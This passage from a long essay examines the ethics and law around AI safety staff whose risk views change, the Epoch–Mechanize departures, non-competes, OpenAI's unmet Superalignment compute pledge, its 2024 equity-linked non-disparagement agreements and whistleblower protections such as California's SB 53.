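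| Supported exit | Jobs that need the belief, with no suitable alternative | Staff hide their doubts to avoid it |

By default, an employee whose views on AI risk change should say openly what has changed and why, and carry on working. This is hard in a field where colleagues often share houses and friends, because a doubter may fear losing those as well as a promotion. Leaders can help by telling staff in advance that dissent won't affect their pay, and by including disagreements in the organisation's reports when they bear on the conclusions.

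Recusal suits conflicts of interest better than differences of opinion. An evaluator who is negotiating for a job at an AI company should stop evaluating its models, whatever he thinks about AI risk. But an organisation should not remove an evaluator merely because she thinks the risk is small, since the remaining evaluators would all lean towards thinking it is large.

An advocate who no longer believes the campaign's message will usually have to stop speaking for it. She may be able to move to operations or data analysis at the same salary, but a charity with a dozen staff often has no such vacancy. It should then help her leave by offering several months' pay, time to look for work and an honest reference. Three months at $10,000 a month would cost $30,000, which is a lot for a small charity, but advocates who can't afford to leave have a strong incentive to keep saying things they no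 longer believe.

Employees, in turn, should tell their employer once they can no longer do part of the job sincerely, or once they have begun planning a venture that colleagues would want to know about before sharing confidential work.

### What US law allows

Employment in almost every US state is at will, so either side can end it at any time and for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and doesn't protect a private charity's staff from their employer. Federal law does forbid religious discrimination, and this protection can extend to moral convictions held as strongly as religious beliefs, but an employee would struggle to describe a 2% estimate of the chance of catastrophe as such a conviction.

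California, where many AI safety organisations have offices, gives staff more protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities, or to threaten them with dismissal to make them take or avoid political action. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate.

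A Californian charity would therefore run a serious legal risk if it dismissed a researcher for campaigning at weekends against an AI safety bill that the charity supported. The statute gives much less protection to someone who only tells a colleague that AI takeover is unlikely, because a private forecast probably isn't political activity. It also doesn't require a campaign group to keep a spokesperson who contradicts the campaign while speaking for the group.

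### What British law allows

In Britain the Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants and employees from discrimination because of a philosophical belief, or the lack of one. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the leading case on which beliefs qualify, the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that the law could protect a belief that people have a moral duty to act against climate change. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, had claimed that the company made him redundant because he held that belief.

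The tribunal set five conditions. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, and have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights.

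Most forecasts about AI would probably fail the second condition. In an earlier case, *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate had objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little evidence about the effects. The tribunal treated this as an opinion about evidence, which the law on belief did not protect. A forecast such as "I now put the risk at 2%" looks similar. But a belief in a duty to protect future generations from AI might meet all five conditions if someone organises their life around it. So might an equally deep conviction that people have a duty to develop technology quickly to relieve suffering. If a tribunal accepted that the first belief was protected, an employee who no longer held it could argue that the Act protected their lack of belief too.

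Two later cases matter for research groups and campaigning charities. Maya Forstater, a visiting fellow at the think tank CGD Europe, lost her position after posting her view that people cannot change sex. In 2021 the appeal tribunal ruled that the Act protected her belief, and said that only extreme views, like those of Nazism or totalitarianism, would fail the last of the five conditions. Another tribunal later found that the think tank had discriminated against her, and awarded her about £100,000. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer who dismisses somebody for expressing a protected belief in an objectionable way must show that the dismissal was proportionate.

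An employer may still require a particular belief if the job genuinely calls for it and the requirement is proportionate. A campaign against dangerous AI could plausibly require its chief spokesperson to share its belief about the danger, but would find it very hard to justify requiring the same of an accountant or a data engineer. It should decide which posts need the belief before advertising them, because a tribunal will be suspicious of a requirement it adds only after an employee has changed their mind.

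## What may former staff do with what they learned?

Even careful hiring won't stop some staff from leaving for work their employer disapproves of. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, much of the anger was about what they had gained with donors' money and might now use to speed up AI.

### The charge of betrayal

Michael Dickens wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Mechanize's founders had taken money for AI safety work and were allegedly using the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted. He said that this, rather than capabilities work in itself, would make their conduct a betrayal. He first described the funders as wanting to slow AI down, but corrected his comment after Leong objected that Open Philanthropy may only have wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding AI up. Dickens also admitted that he didn't know which results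 Mechanize was using. Dyos quotes an X user who took the company's launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding capabilities work, but a launch announcement can't confirm that.

Jason, who had raised the question of refunds, imagined a new lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, gains skill and a reputation through its money and mentors, then goes straight to a highly paid job with a timber company. He would consider her something of a traitor, even if she took no documents with her. He thought people often recognise that accepting significant resources from someone creates a temporary duty not to work for the other side. Former government officials face time limits of this kind, partly because even appearing to profit from public service damages trust.

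The strongest form of the charge is that donors who feared AI paid for years of somebody's training and helped build his reputation. Other people spoke freely to him because they trusted his employer. He then almost immediately used these advantages to hasten what the donors feared, and stood to get rich from it. The donors could reasonably feel wronged even if no grant agreement forbade what he did.

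### Barnett's defence

Barnett answered that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with its own investors and had no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work. He added that it did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' previous jobs "in any substantial capacity". As far as he knew, there was nothing about slowing AI in the grant that paid his salary. Even if there had been, he thought it absurd to expect a former employee to follow past funders' preferences for ever, because people change jobs and their views develop.

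Leong thought words like "meaningfully" left room for some use of Epoch's work. Barnett complained that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence and after a clear denial, which he called cult-like. He later conceded that the phrase had probably inflamed the argument more than it clarified it. Leong explained that many people, including him, had been too trusting of OpenAI and of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. Barnett was right that his accusers had to supply the evidence, but he could have ended much of the argument by listing anything from Epoch that Mechanize intended to use.

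Barnett also denied that he had abandoned effective altruism. He said he still believed in using evidence to improve the world, prioritising problems by their scale, and giving weight to foreigners and animals. He thought slowing AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the community, although it rests on doubtful factual assumptions. Leong replied that founding a company goes beyond academic disagreement, and that a community can welcome an argument while condemning people who act on it.

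Barnett makes a moral case for faster AI in his other forum comments. He expects advanced AI to speed up medical research, which could save many people now alive, including members of his family. He finds the long-term arguments for delay weak and uncertain by comparison. Since he gives substantial weight both to people alive today and to all beings who may ever live, he concludes that acceleration is morally acceptable if developers pair it with adequate safety measures. For the same reason, he wouldn't shame staff at companies such as Anthropic, which he sees as trying to build AI both quickly and safely.

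Two parts of this case are weaker than they look. Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will go extinct this century at around 1%, but he counts AI systems as intelligent life, so the estimate is compatible with a much higher chance that AI outlives humanity. Mechanize has little control over whether his condition about safety measures is met, because it sells training environments and its customers decide how carefully to use the resulting models.

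### A fair trade?

Several people who disagree with Barnett about AI still rejected the charge. Neel Nanda said that, as far as he could tell, the founders were getting no undue benefit from Epoch's funders beyond less tangible things such as skills and reputation. He saw a mutually beneficial trade between parties whose values partly overlap, in which the funders got research, the researchers got salaries and experience, and neither had to adopt the other's outlook. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, thought the founders' beliefs were wrong but that anyone who held them would have had plenty of reason to start the company.

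Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, looked up "sell-out" and "traitor" in a dictionary. He argued that a sell-out betrays his own principles for convenience, whereas Barnett evidently thinks Mechanize is good for the world, or at least not bad. A traitor is gravely disloyal to something, and people can't be disloyal to a cause they never believed in. Grunewald was less certain about loyalty to the AI safety community, because many people had considered Epoch's staff part of it, whether or not the staff did.

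Barnett has the best answer to the charge because he had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years before the launch. Anyone who funded or confided in him could have found out what he thought. Besiroglu's position is more awkward because he co-founded Epoch and was its associate director while it sought money from people worried about AI. Dickens blamed him more than Barnett for that reason. If Besiroglu knew that donors misunderstood his aims, he should have corrected them, but nobody has shown that he knew. Jason himself said he would probably acquit Barnett, though he didn't want others to conclude that no such duty exists.

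Nanda's description also leaves out everyone who wasn't part of the bargain. Epoch's funders and staff could all have been satisfied with it while increasing a risk to other people. That would be a reason to oppose Mechanize, but it would apply equally to a company whose founders had never received a charitable grant.

The argument resumed in 2026 over the Falcon Fund, which is on Manifund, a platform for financing charitable projects. According to a description of the investor Marcus Abramovitch's record, he had nudged his friend Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. One commenter objected to listing this as an AI safety success, because Mechanize aims to replace human labour and its founders deny that misaligned AI is a serious concern.

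Abramovitch replied that he hadn't nudged Erdil, who was already starting the company, and had invested because he expected a good return. He said the founders had no trouble raising money and his share replaced part of another investor's. He also said he had given around $450,000 to animal welfare in five months and would have given less without the investment. The person who had included the story accepted responsibility for any errors and, after talking to Abramovitch again, said the main nudge had been to convince the founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their plans.

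The same person called the idea that leaving Epoch betrayed its funders "quite fake", and strongly supported people's right to leave and start new organisations. Epoch had continued to do well, and most companies benefit the world, keeping on average only 2.2% of the value they create. That average is weak evidence about a company whose critics fear it will harm people who never buy its products. Epoch's success is better evidence. Leong had predicted the departures would make it harder for Epoch to raise money, but Coefficient Giving renewed its support in 2026.

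### What a leaver takes

General skills belong to the person who has them. A researcher who learned at a charity how to design good tests of AI systems can use that skill anywhere, and courts in the United States and Britain protect this freedom. An employer that pays for an expensive course can sometimes have the employee agree to repay part of the fee if she leaves soon afterwards, but she keeps what she learned. If former staff owe donors anything for ordinary experience, they owe gratitude, which the community can enforce only through praise and criticism.

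Former staff also keep the good reputation they earned, but they have to describe it honestly. Besiroglu may truthfully tell investors that he co-founded Epoch, but he shouldn't imply that Epoch endorses Mechanize. If a former employee implies such an endorsement when selling a product, the law on misleading advertising and trade marks gives Epoch some protection. Employers can help prevent that impression by keeping their farewells more neutral than Epoch's repost of the Mechanize announcement.

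Anyone may use published results, including the people who produced them. Copyright protects a report's wording and the code behind it, subject to the publisher's licence, but not the facts or ideas. An organisation that publishes an estimate of how fast AI is improving knows that AI companies will read it. It would be odd to let every company act on the estimate except one founded by its authors. Dickens suspected that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had helped him decide that a start-up would be profitable. That is quite likely, but Epoch had published its main findings on those trends.

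Former staff should keep unpublished results confidential until the organisation publishes them. Suppose an evaluator tests ten AI systems and learns that all of them fail at the same kind of office task. A former employee who plans to sell training environments would know exactly what to build, months before any competitor. In the United States, the evaluator could sue under trade-secret law if the result is valuable because it is secret and the evaluator took reasonable steps to protect it. Small charities often share results in open chat channels without marking them confidential, which makes such a case harder to win. A written confidentiality agreement helps if it covers particular kinds of information and leaves former staff free to criticise the organisation or report wrongdoing.

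Leong wanted a broader norm, under which people could speak to a forecasting group almost as freely as to a doctor or lawyer. One critic pointed out that doctors keep specific facts about patients secret, whereas Leong seemed to want a rule against ever using information against the interests of whoever supplied it. Under such a rule, researchers who left OpenAI because they feared its products could use their experience only in ways OpenAI approved of. The objection is serious because many AI safety organisations rely on those researchers. A duty to protect what somebody said in confidence is fair to both sides, but a duty never to oppose a former employer would mostly protect AI companies, which employ far more people than safety organisations do.

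Code, datasets and private benchmarks are usually the employer's property. An employee who writes software as part of her job doesn't normally own the copyright, so she needs permission to take a copy. She may later build something similar from general knowledge, but a closer resemblance to the original makes a lawsuit more likely. Some assets belong to third parties, such as the FrontierMath questions that OpenAI commissioned and owned.

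Contacts fall somewhere between skill and property. A former employee can call an investor she met at a conference, but she shouldn't export the charity's donor database, which may be a trade secret. Recruiting colleagues is riskier for someone who still works there. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court held a publishing company's president liable for secretly helping a rival recruit the company's staff. A junior researcher who asks a friend to join her start-up faces much less risk than a director who uses staff meetings to choose a founding team.

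The Mechanize founders probably attracted investors mainly through their skill and reputation, which no employer can take back. Donors who object to that use of their money therefore have to rely mainly on norms, and a norm is fair only if staff know about it before they take the job.

### Planning a company while still employed

A staff member who plans a new venture before leaving has a conflict of interest, even if she never copies a file. A research lead who intends to sell training environments may favour studies that show which environments AI companies need, or treat a possible customer gently in a report. These choices can harm the charity even if all the results are accurate and public.

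US law generally lets employees form a company, rent an office and talk to investors while employed, as long as they don't start competing or use their employer's time, equipment or confidential information. Directors and senior managers owe stricter duties. In California, an employer can't claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or planned research or results from her work there. AI training tasks that a benchmark researcher writes at weekends could easily fall within that exception.

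An employee who plans to launch a start-up should tell her employer once the plan is definite enough to affect her judgement, and certainly before she asks investors for money or colleagues to join. She needn't report idle conversations about start-ups. But an employee who expects instant dismissal will stay silent for as long as possible, so the employer should promise in advance not to dismiss anyone merely for disclosing a plan.

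Once she has disclosed the start-up, she should withdraw from decisions that could help it. Somebody else should choose which benchmarks to build, negotiate with AI companies that might become her customers, and read those companies' confidential results. She can continue work that has little to do with the start-up. If almost all her work is related to it, she and her employer should agree on an early departure date. Besiroglu and Erdil stayed at Epoch for about a month after announcing Mechanize. Epoch knew about the conflict during that month, but the public doesn't know when they first disclosed it or whether Epoch changed their duties.

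If the new company wants something the charity owns, it should pay the market price. Epoch AI follows a similar principle with its industry partners, aiming to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise them. US tax law supports this for public charities. Suppose a charity sells a benchmark worth $1 million to its former associate director for $200,000. The US tax authority can treat the $800,000 difference as an excess benefit, meaning value an insider received without paying for it. He would owe a tax of 25%, or $200,000, and would also have to repay the $800,000. If he doesn't repay it, the tax can rise to 200%. The rule covers people who had substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, so he couldn't avoid it by leaving just before the sale.

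Directors with no stake in the company should approve the sale, using an independent valuation. They could instead publish the benchmark, which would remove the founder's advantage. But if the benchmark would mainly help companies train more capable models, publishing it could do more harm than selling it to one of them, and the charity may prefer to keep it private.

### Why a ban on joining AI companies rarely works

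In California, an organisation can't avoid these difficulties by making staff promise not to join or found an AI company for a year after leaving. A state law dating from 1872 voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which restrict where somebody may work after leaving a job. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception even for narrow restrictions. Since 2024 the state has treated such clauses as unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and employees can sue an employer that tries to use one. The law makes an exception for people who sell their share of a business, but this doesn't cover a charity's founders, because nobody owns shares in a charity.

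Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key employees of Thinking Machines Lab had left within a week and were returning to OpenAI, a direct rival. A small charity is unlikely to do better than a $12 billion company at keeping staff from leaving for a rival.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban non-competes across almost the whole country in April 2024. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore still varies by state. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban most non-competes, while courts in many other states will enforce a reasonable one. The rule might not have helped the staff of many charities anyway, because the FTC's powers mainly cover organisations that operate for profit.

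British employers have more freedom. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that English courts will enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information or customer relationships. The law sets no maximum length or minimum salary, and the employer needn't pay the former employee while the restriction lasts. Courts sometimes accept a non-compete because sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from an employee's general experience. A British evaluator might therefore be able to stop a senior researcher who knows several companies' unreleased test results from joining one of their rivals for a few months. It probably couldn't enforce a ban on all capabilities work, because moral disapproval of a former employee's new job isn't the usual kind of business interest.

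Even this limited power may shrink. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a law to restrict non-competes, mainly so that start-ups can hire more easily. He was not discussing AI safety, but Mechanize is the kind of company he wants to help. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the autumn Budget left open whether there would be a ban, a time limit or a salary threshold, and whether the law would affect existing contracts. The government has promised a detailed position in early 2027. The law may never pass, since Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) lists attempts at reform going back to 2016, none of which became law.

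According to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026), the UK's competition authority called non-compete clauses "blunt" and suggested that employers rely more on narrower tools such as confidentiality agreements and garden leave. An employee on garden leave stays away from work but receives full pay until her notice ends. Garden leave suits an evaluator quite well because test results about a particular AI model go out of date quickly. But six months' leave for someone who earns $10,000 a month would cost a charity $60,000 in salary alone, so the charity should probably reserve it for the few people with the most sensitive knowledge.

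### Personal pledges

Staff can also make their own commitments. Leo Gao, who has worked at OpenAI for five years, proposed a pledge for safety employees at AI companies. They would promise not to work on capabilities, and to turn down any project, even one the company called safety work, unless they thought it would do more good than harm. They would acknowledge that capabilities work might bring promotion or respect, and commit to resisting that temptation. Gao later added that they should stay in touch with people outside the leading companies whose opinions on safety they respect, and who could criticise their plans. He said he had more or less followed these rules throughout his time at OpenAI.

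The hardest problem is deciding what the pledge forbids. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Gao said his pledge would have stopped him from improving the method directly, but not from studying how models learn to exploit the ratings. One critic thought nobody could maintain this line, because future ways of making AI safe will also make it more useful, and anyone who avoids all capabilities work will contribute nothing to safety. Another suggested promising to look for the most valuable project available and to count any acceleration against it. That is more flexible, but people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the side effects, so Gao's firmer rule has some advantage.

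Others thought the pledge too weak. One commenter argued that safety staff help AI companies simply by working there, and should quit. Someone replied that their replacements would care less about risk, which would make the companies more reckless. Another critic expected people to make excuses once keeping the pledge required sacrifice. One person suggested that employees who speed up AI should compensate by donating part of their salary to safety work. But people who have misjudged what makes AI safer may repeat the mistake when they donate. Another participant proposed giving away everything above about $100,000 to a randomly chosen, ineffective charity, since that would at least remove the financial reason to stay.

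Gao's pledge would not have prevented the founding of Mechanize, because Barnett openly favours faster AI and would have had no reason to sign. The pledge could have more effect on someone who is worried about AI risk now and fears that money or status will change their mind later. It should state whether it still applies after an honest change of view, because that is when the person will most want to be released.

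For AI safety organisations, a narrower voluntary pledge seems more promising, because optimists about AI could sign it too. A researcher could promise to disclose any plan to start a company before seeking investors, to take no private data, and to wait six months before selling anything closely based on her research. The employer should keep the waiting period voluntary, because a Californian court would probably treat a compulsory one as a non-compete.

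## What should happen when an organisation's leaders become less worried?

If an analyst at a research group becomes less worried about AI risk, her manager can question a complacent paragraph before the group publishes it. A director who becomes less worried can reshape the whole programme, and he usually answers only to a board that meets a few times a year. Outsiders also take his opinions as the organisation's, and because he does the hiring, the change can outlast him. If he fills six posts in a twelve-person group with people who share his new outlook, they will make up half the staff from whom the board may pick his successor.

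### What leaders should disclose

A director who becomes less worried about AI risk should tell the board first, because it employs him and can respond before he commits the organisation to anything. Telling the board privately also does him little harm if he later changes his mind again. He should do so once his new view starts to affect a decision, such as whether to renew a project. Board members should then ask which of his decisions over the past year would have gone differently if he had been as worried as before, because he may not have noticed a pattern himself.

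A director who becomes less worried about AI risk should soon tell staff and the main funders himself. Staff may need to know before the funders do, because they turn down other jobs based on what they believe about the organisation. The most urgent case is a candidate who has a job offer from the organisation. If the director lets her resign from another post while he privately plans to drop the work she applied for, he wrongs her, even if the advertisement was accurate when he wrote it.

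A leader can also say which opinions are only his own, as Sevilla did during the Epoch dispute. That helps readers, but it changes little inside the organisation if he still chooses every project. Someone else needs the final say on the decisions his view is most likely to affect. A deputy who is still worried could decide whether a finding about dangerous behaviour goes into a report's summary. Outsiders also shouldn't infer from a revised policy alone, such as Anthropic's in 2026, that the leaders have stopped worrying.

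If the director becomes much less worried about AI risk, the board should review the organisation's mission. The director should give evidence but not vote, and the board could ask two outside experts who disagree with each other to assess the director's reasons. If the board finds that the danger has shrunk, it should be willing to change the mission after consulting the donors whose money it still holds. If it isn't persuaded, it has to decide whether the director can carry out a mission he doubts.

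Whether a leader who becomes less worried should stay depends on the job, as it does for other staff. The head of a statistics group can usually stay, while the head of a campaign to slow AI down should step down. If the leader directs a research group, a colleague could take over the contested part of the research agenda. But if that part is most of the agenda, the director would no longer be directing most of the research and should step down too. In either case, the director shouldn't choose who takes over.

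The obvious objection to making leaders announce their doubts is that it discourages candour. A director who must report every doubt has a reason not to explore any, and his staff will follow his example. Opinions about AI also change often, and Sevilla reasonably complained that announcing every change takes time.

A duty that starts only when a doubt affects decisions avoids most of this, but it leaves the director to judge when that has happened, and it can miss a slow change. If his estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by three or four percentage points a year, from 20% to 5% over four years, no single drop would seem worth a meeting. The board could therefore ask all senior staff to write down their estimates and main reasons once a year, in confidence. Asking everyone routinely avoids singling anyone out, and it would also show the board if a director had become far more frightened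 than the evidence warranted. The board should promise that nobody will be dismissed for an answer alone, and it should keep that promise.

### Was OpenAI founded for safety?

OpenAI is the best-documented case of staff accusing leaders of neglecting AI risk, but people disagree about how far safety was its original purpose. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI's founding charter required it to prioritise safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But Fortune (2023) described the original mission as democratising the benefits of advanced AI, through a nonprofit that would be everything Google and DeepMind were not.

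These aims can conflict. Someone who mainly wants to spread the benefits will release a powerful model widely, while someone who mainly fears a catastrophe may restrict access to it. The jury never decided what OpenAI had promised at its founding. Both aims were probably present from the start, so a general charge that OpenAI abandoned safety is hard to prove. It is easier to judge the company by particular promises it made later.

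It is also unclear whether Altman became less worried. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. Three months later he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He may have changed his mind about which danger matters most. The staff who criticised him in 2024 mostly objected to how the company used its resources, and he could have made those choices without changing his beliefs.

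### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, warned that such AI could cause human extinction and admitted that nobody knew how to steer it. OpenAI said it was dedicating computing power, or compute, to the problem, in the amount of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The announcement also urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, so some may have joined because of the promised compute.

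Less than a year later, six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that share. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team's quarterly budgets fell far short, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which cost the team Sutskever's influence. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

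Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20,000 chips for all four years, an average of 5,000 a year, or very few until the final year. The pledge also covered only compute secured by that date, though many people had understood it as a fifth of whatever OpenAI had. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, it would have 800,000 in the fourth year, and 20,000 would be only 2.5% of the total.

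Later in 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and was still upholding it. The original wording partly supports this. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and said that many teams would contribute. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. OpenAI can't fairly meet the pledge by counting the compute it uses to stop ChatGPT giving offensive answers.

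The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI might still technically keep its promise, but that would do little to help researchers who needed the chips in 2023. If the leaders had decided the work deserved less compute, they should have told the team how much it would get and corrected the public announcement. The researchers could then have designed smaller experiments or left for somewhere that offered more.

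### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

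These departures don't all support Leike's account. Schulman moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but said that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in the subject. OpenAI also later announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent alignment researchers. But the grant doesn't show how much compute OpenAI gives its own alignment researchers, which was Leike's complaint.

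### Exit agreements that tied equity to silence

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to explain why. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that employees earn, or "vest", in stages as they work. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. She wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

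Many technology companies ask leavers to keep secrets, but far fewer threaten to take back pay that people have already earned, as OpenAI did. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual". OpenAI also gave some leavers only seven days to sign, although earlier documents had given them 60, and its lawyer discouraged at least one from taking time to consult their own lawyer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign, even though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

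After Piper's first report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former researcher, later told a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov worked at Anthropic by then, and his declaration supported a court brief by twelve former employees in Musk's case.

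OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May 2024. In a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, it told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. That exception may have left some senior people bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress.

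Former staff still needed OpenAI's permission to sell their equity, because it is a private company and they could usually sell only in sales it organised. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in these sales on equal terms. But when senators asked the company to rule out using access to the sales as a punishment, it only repeated its promise about vested equity.

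A company whose leaders may have changed their priorities should be especially reluctant to buy the silence of departing staff, who are among the few people who can tell outsiders about the change. Donors, regulators and job applicants were less likely to learn about the compute dispute while the agreements were in force.

### What staff may now say

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covers the group's complaint that OpenAI used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. The letter asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, encourage open debate, and set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish staff who went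 public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies would find that last request hardest to accept, because the employee would largely decide when the other channels had failed.

California adopted some of these ideas in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of it or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over them or the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone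 who uses it.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and its special protections don't apply to staff at a small research nonprofit that trains no such models. An engineer in another role who happens to discover a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

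An employee couldn't use SB 53 to report a chief executive merely for losing interest in AI risk. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company now claimed to have given its safety researchers a fifth of its compute when it hadn't, a covered employee could probably report it.

Federal protection has more gaps. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's agreements, because federal rules forbid employers to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. But an AI model can be dangerous without any securities violation. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover former staff and contractors, and reports of substantial dangers that break no law. Congress had not passed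 it by the end of 2025.

People have continued to resign publicly. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no specific failure, so readers could learn little about the company's conduct. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month and explained why much more clearly in a newspaper essay, where she criticised the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her objection was serious, but it had little to do with existential risk.

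### How equity may affect belief

OpenAI's promise protects equity that staff have already earned, but not unvested equity, which employees ordinarily lose when they leave. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she gives up $2.5 million, or $7.5 million if the company's value has tripled by then. Leaving therefore costs her most when the company is doing well, which may also be when its models are becoming more dangerous.

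This can influence what she believes as well as what she does. In experiments that Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman published in 2010, people estimating a company's value leaned towards the side the researchers had assigned them to, even in private estimates where accuracy would earn them money. They seem to have believed their own figures. Nobody has shown how large the effect is among AI researchers, who have far more at stake but also know far more about their subject.

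A company's staff can also become less worried on average without anybody changing their mind. Suppose ten people on a team of 20 think the danger is serious. If five of those ten resign, the worried share falls from half the team to a third. Leaders who then ask the team for its opinion will hear less concern and may mistake that for new evidence about AI.

Adam Scholl proposed on LessWrong in 2024 that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity. He pointed out that evaluators could lose huge sums if their warnings led their employer to stop releasing models. Cash would reduce this conflict of interest, provided the company pays it as people earn it. A $1 million bonus due in two years doesn't depend on the share price, but anyone who resigns before then would lose it.

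The proposal wouldn't make evaluators neutral, since they would still want to keep their jobs and friends. It also leaves out the executives, who usually decide whether to release a model and may hold far more equity than any evaluator. But it is cheap for a large company, and it removes a conflict of interest without anyone having to prove that it biased a particular person. A company that can't persuade good evaluators to accept cash instead of equity should at least disclose in its risk reports how much they hold.

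### What staff are owed when the concern fades

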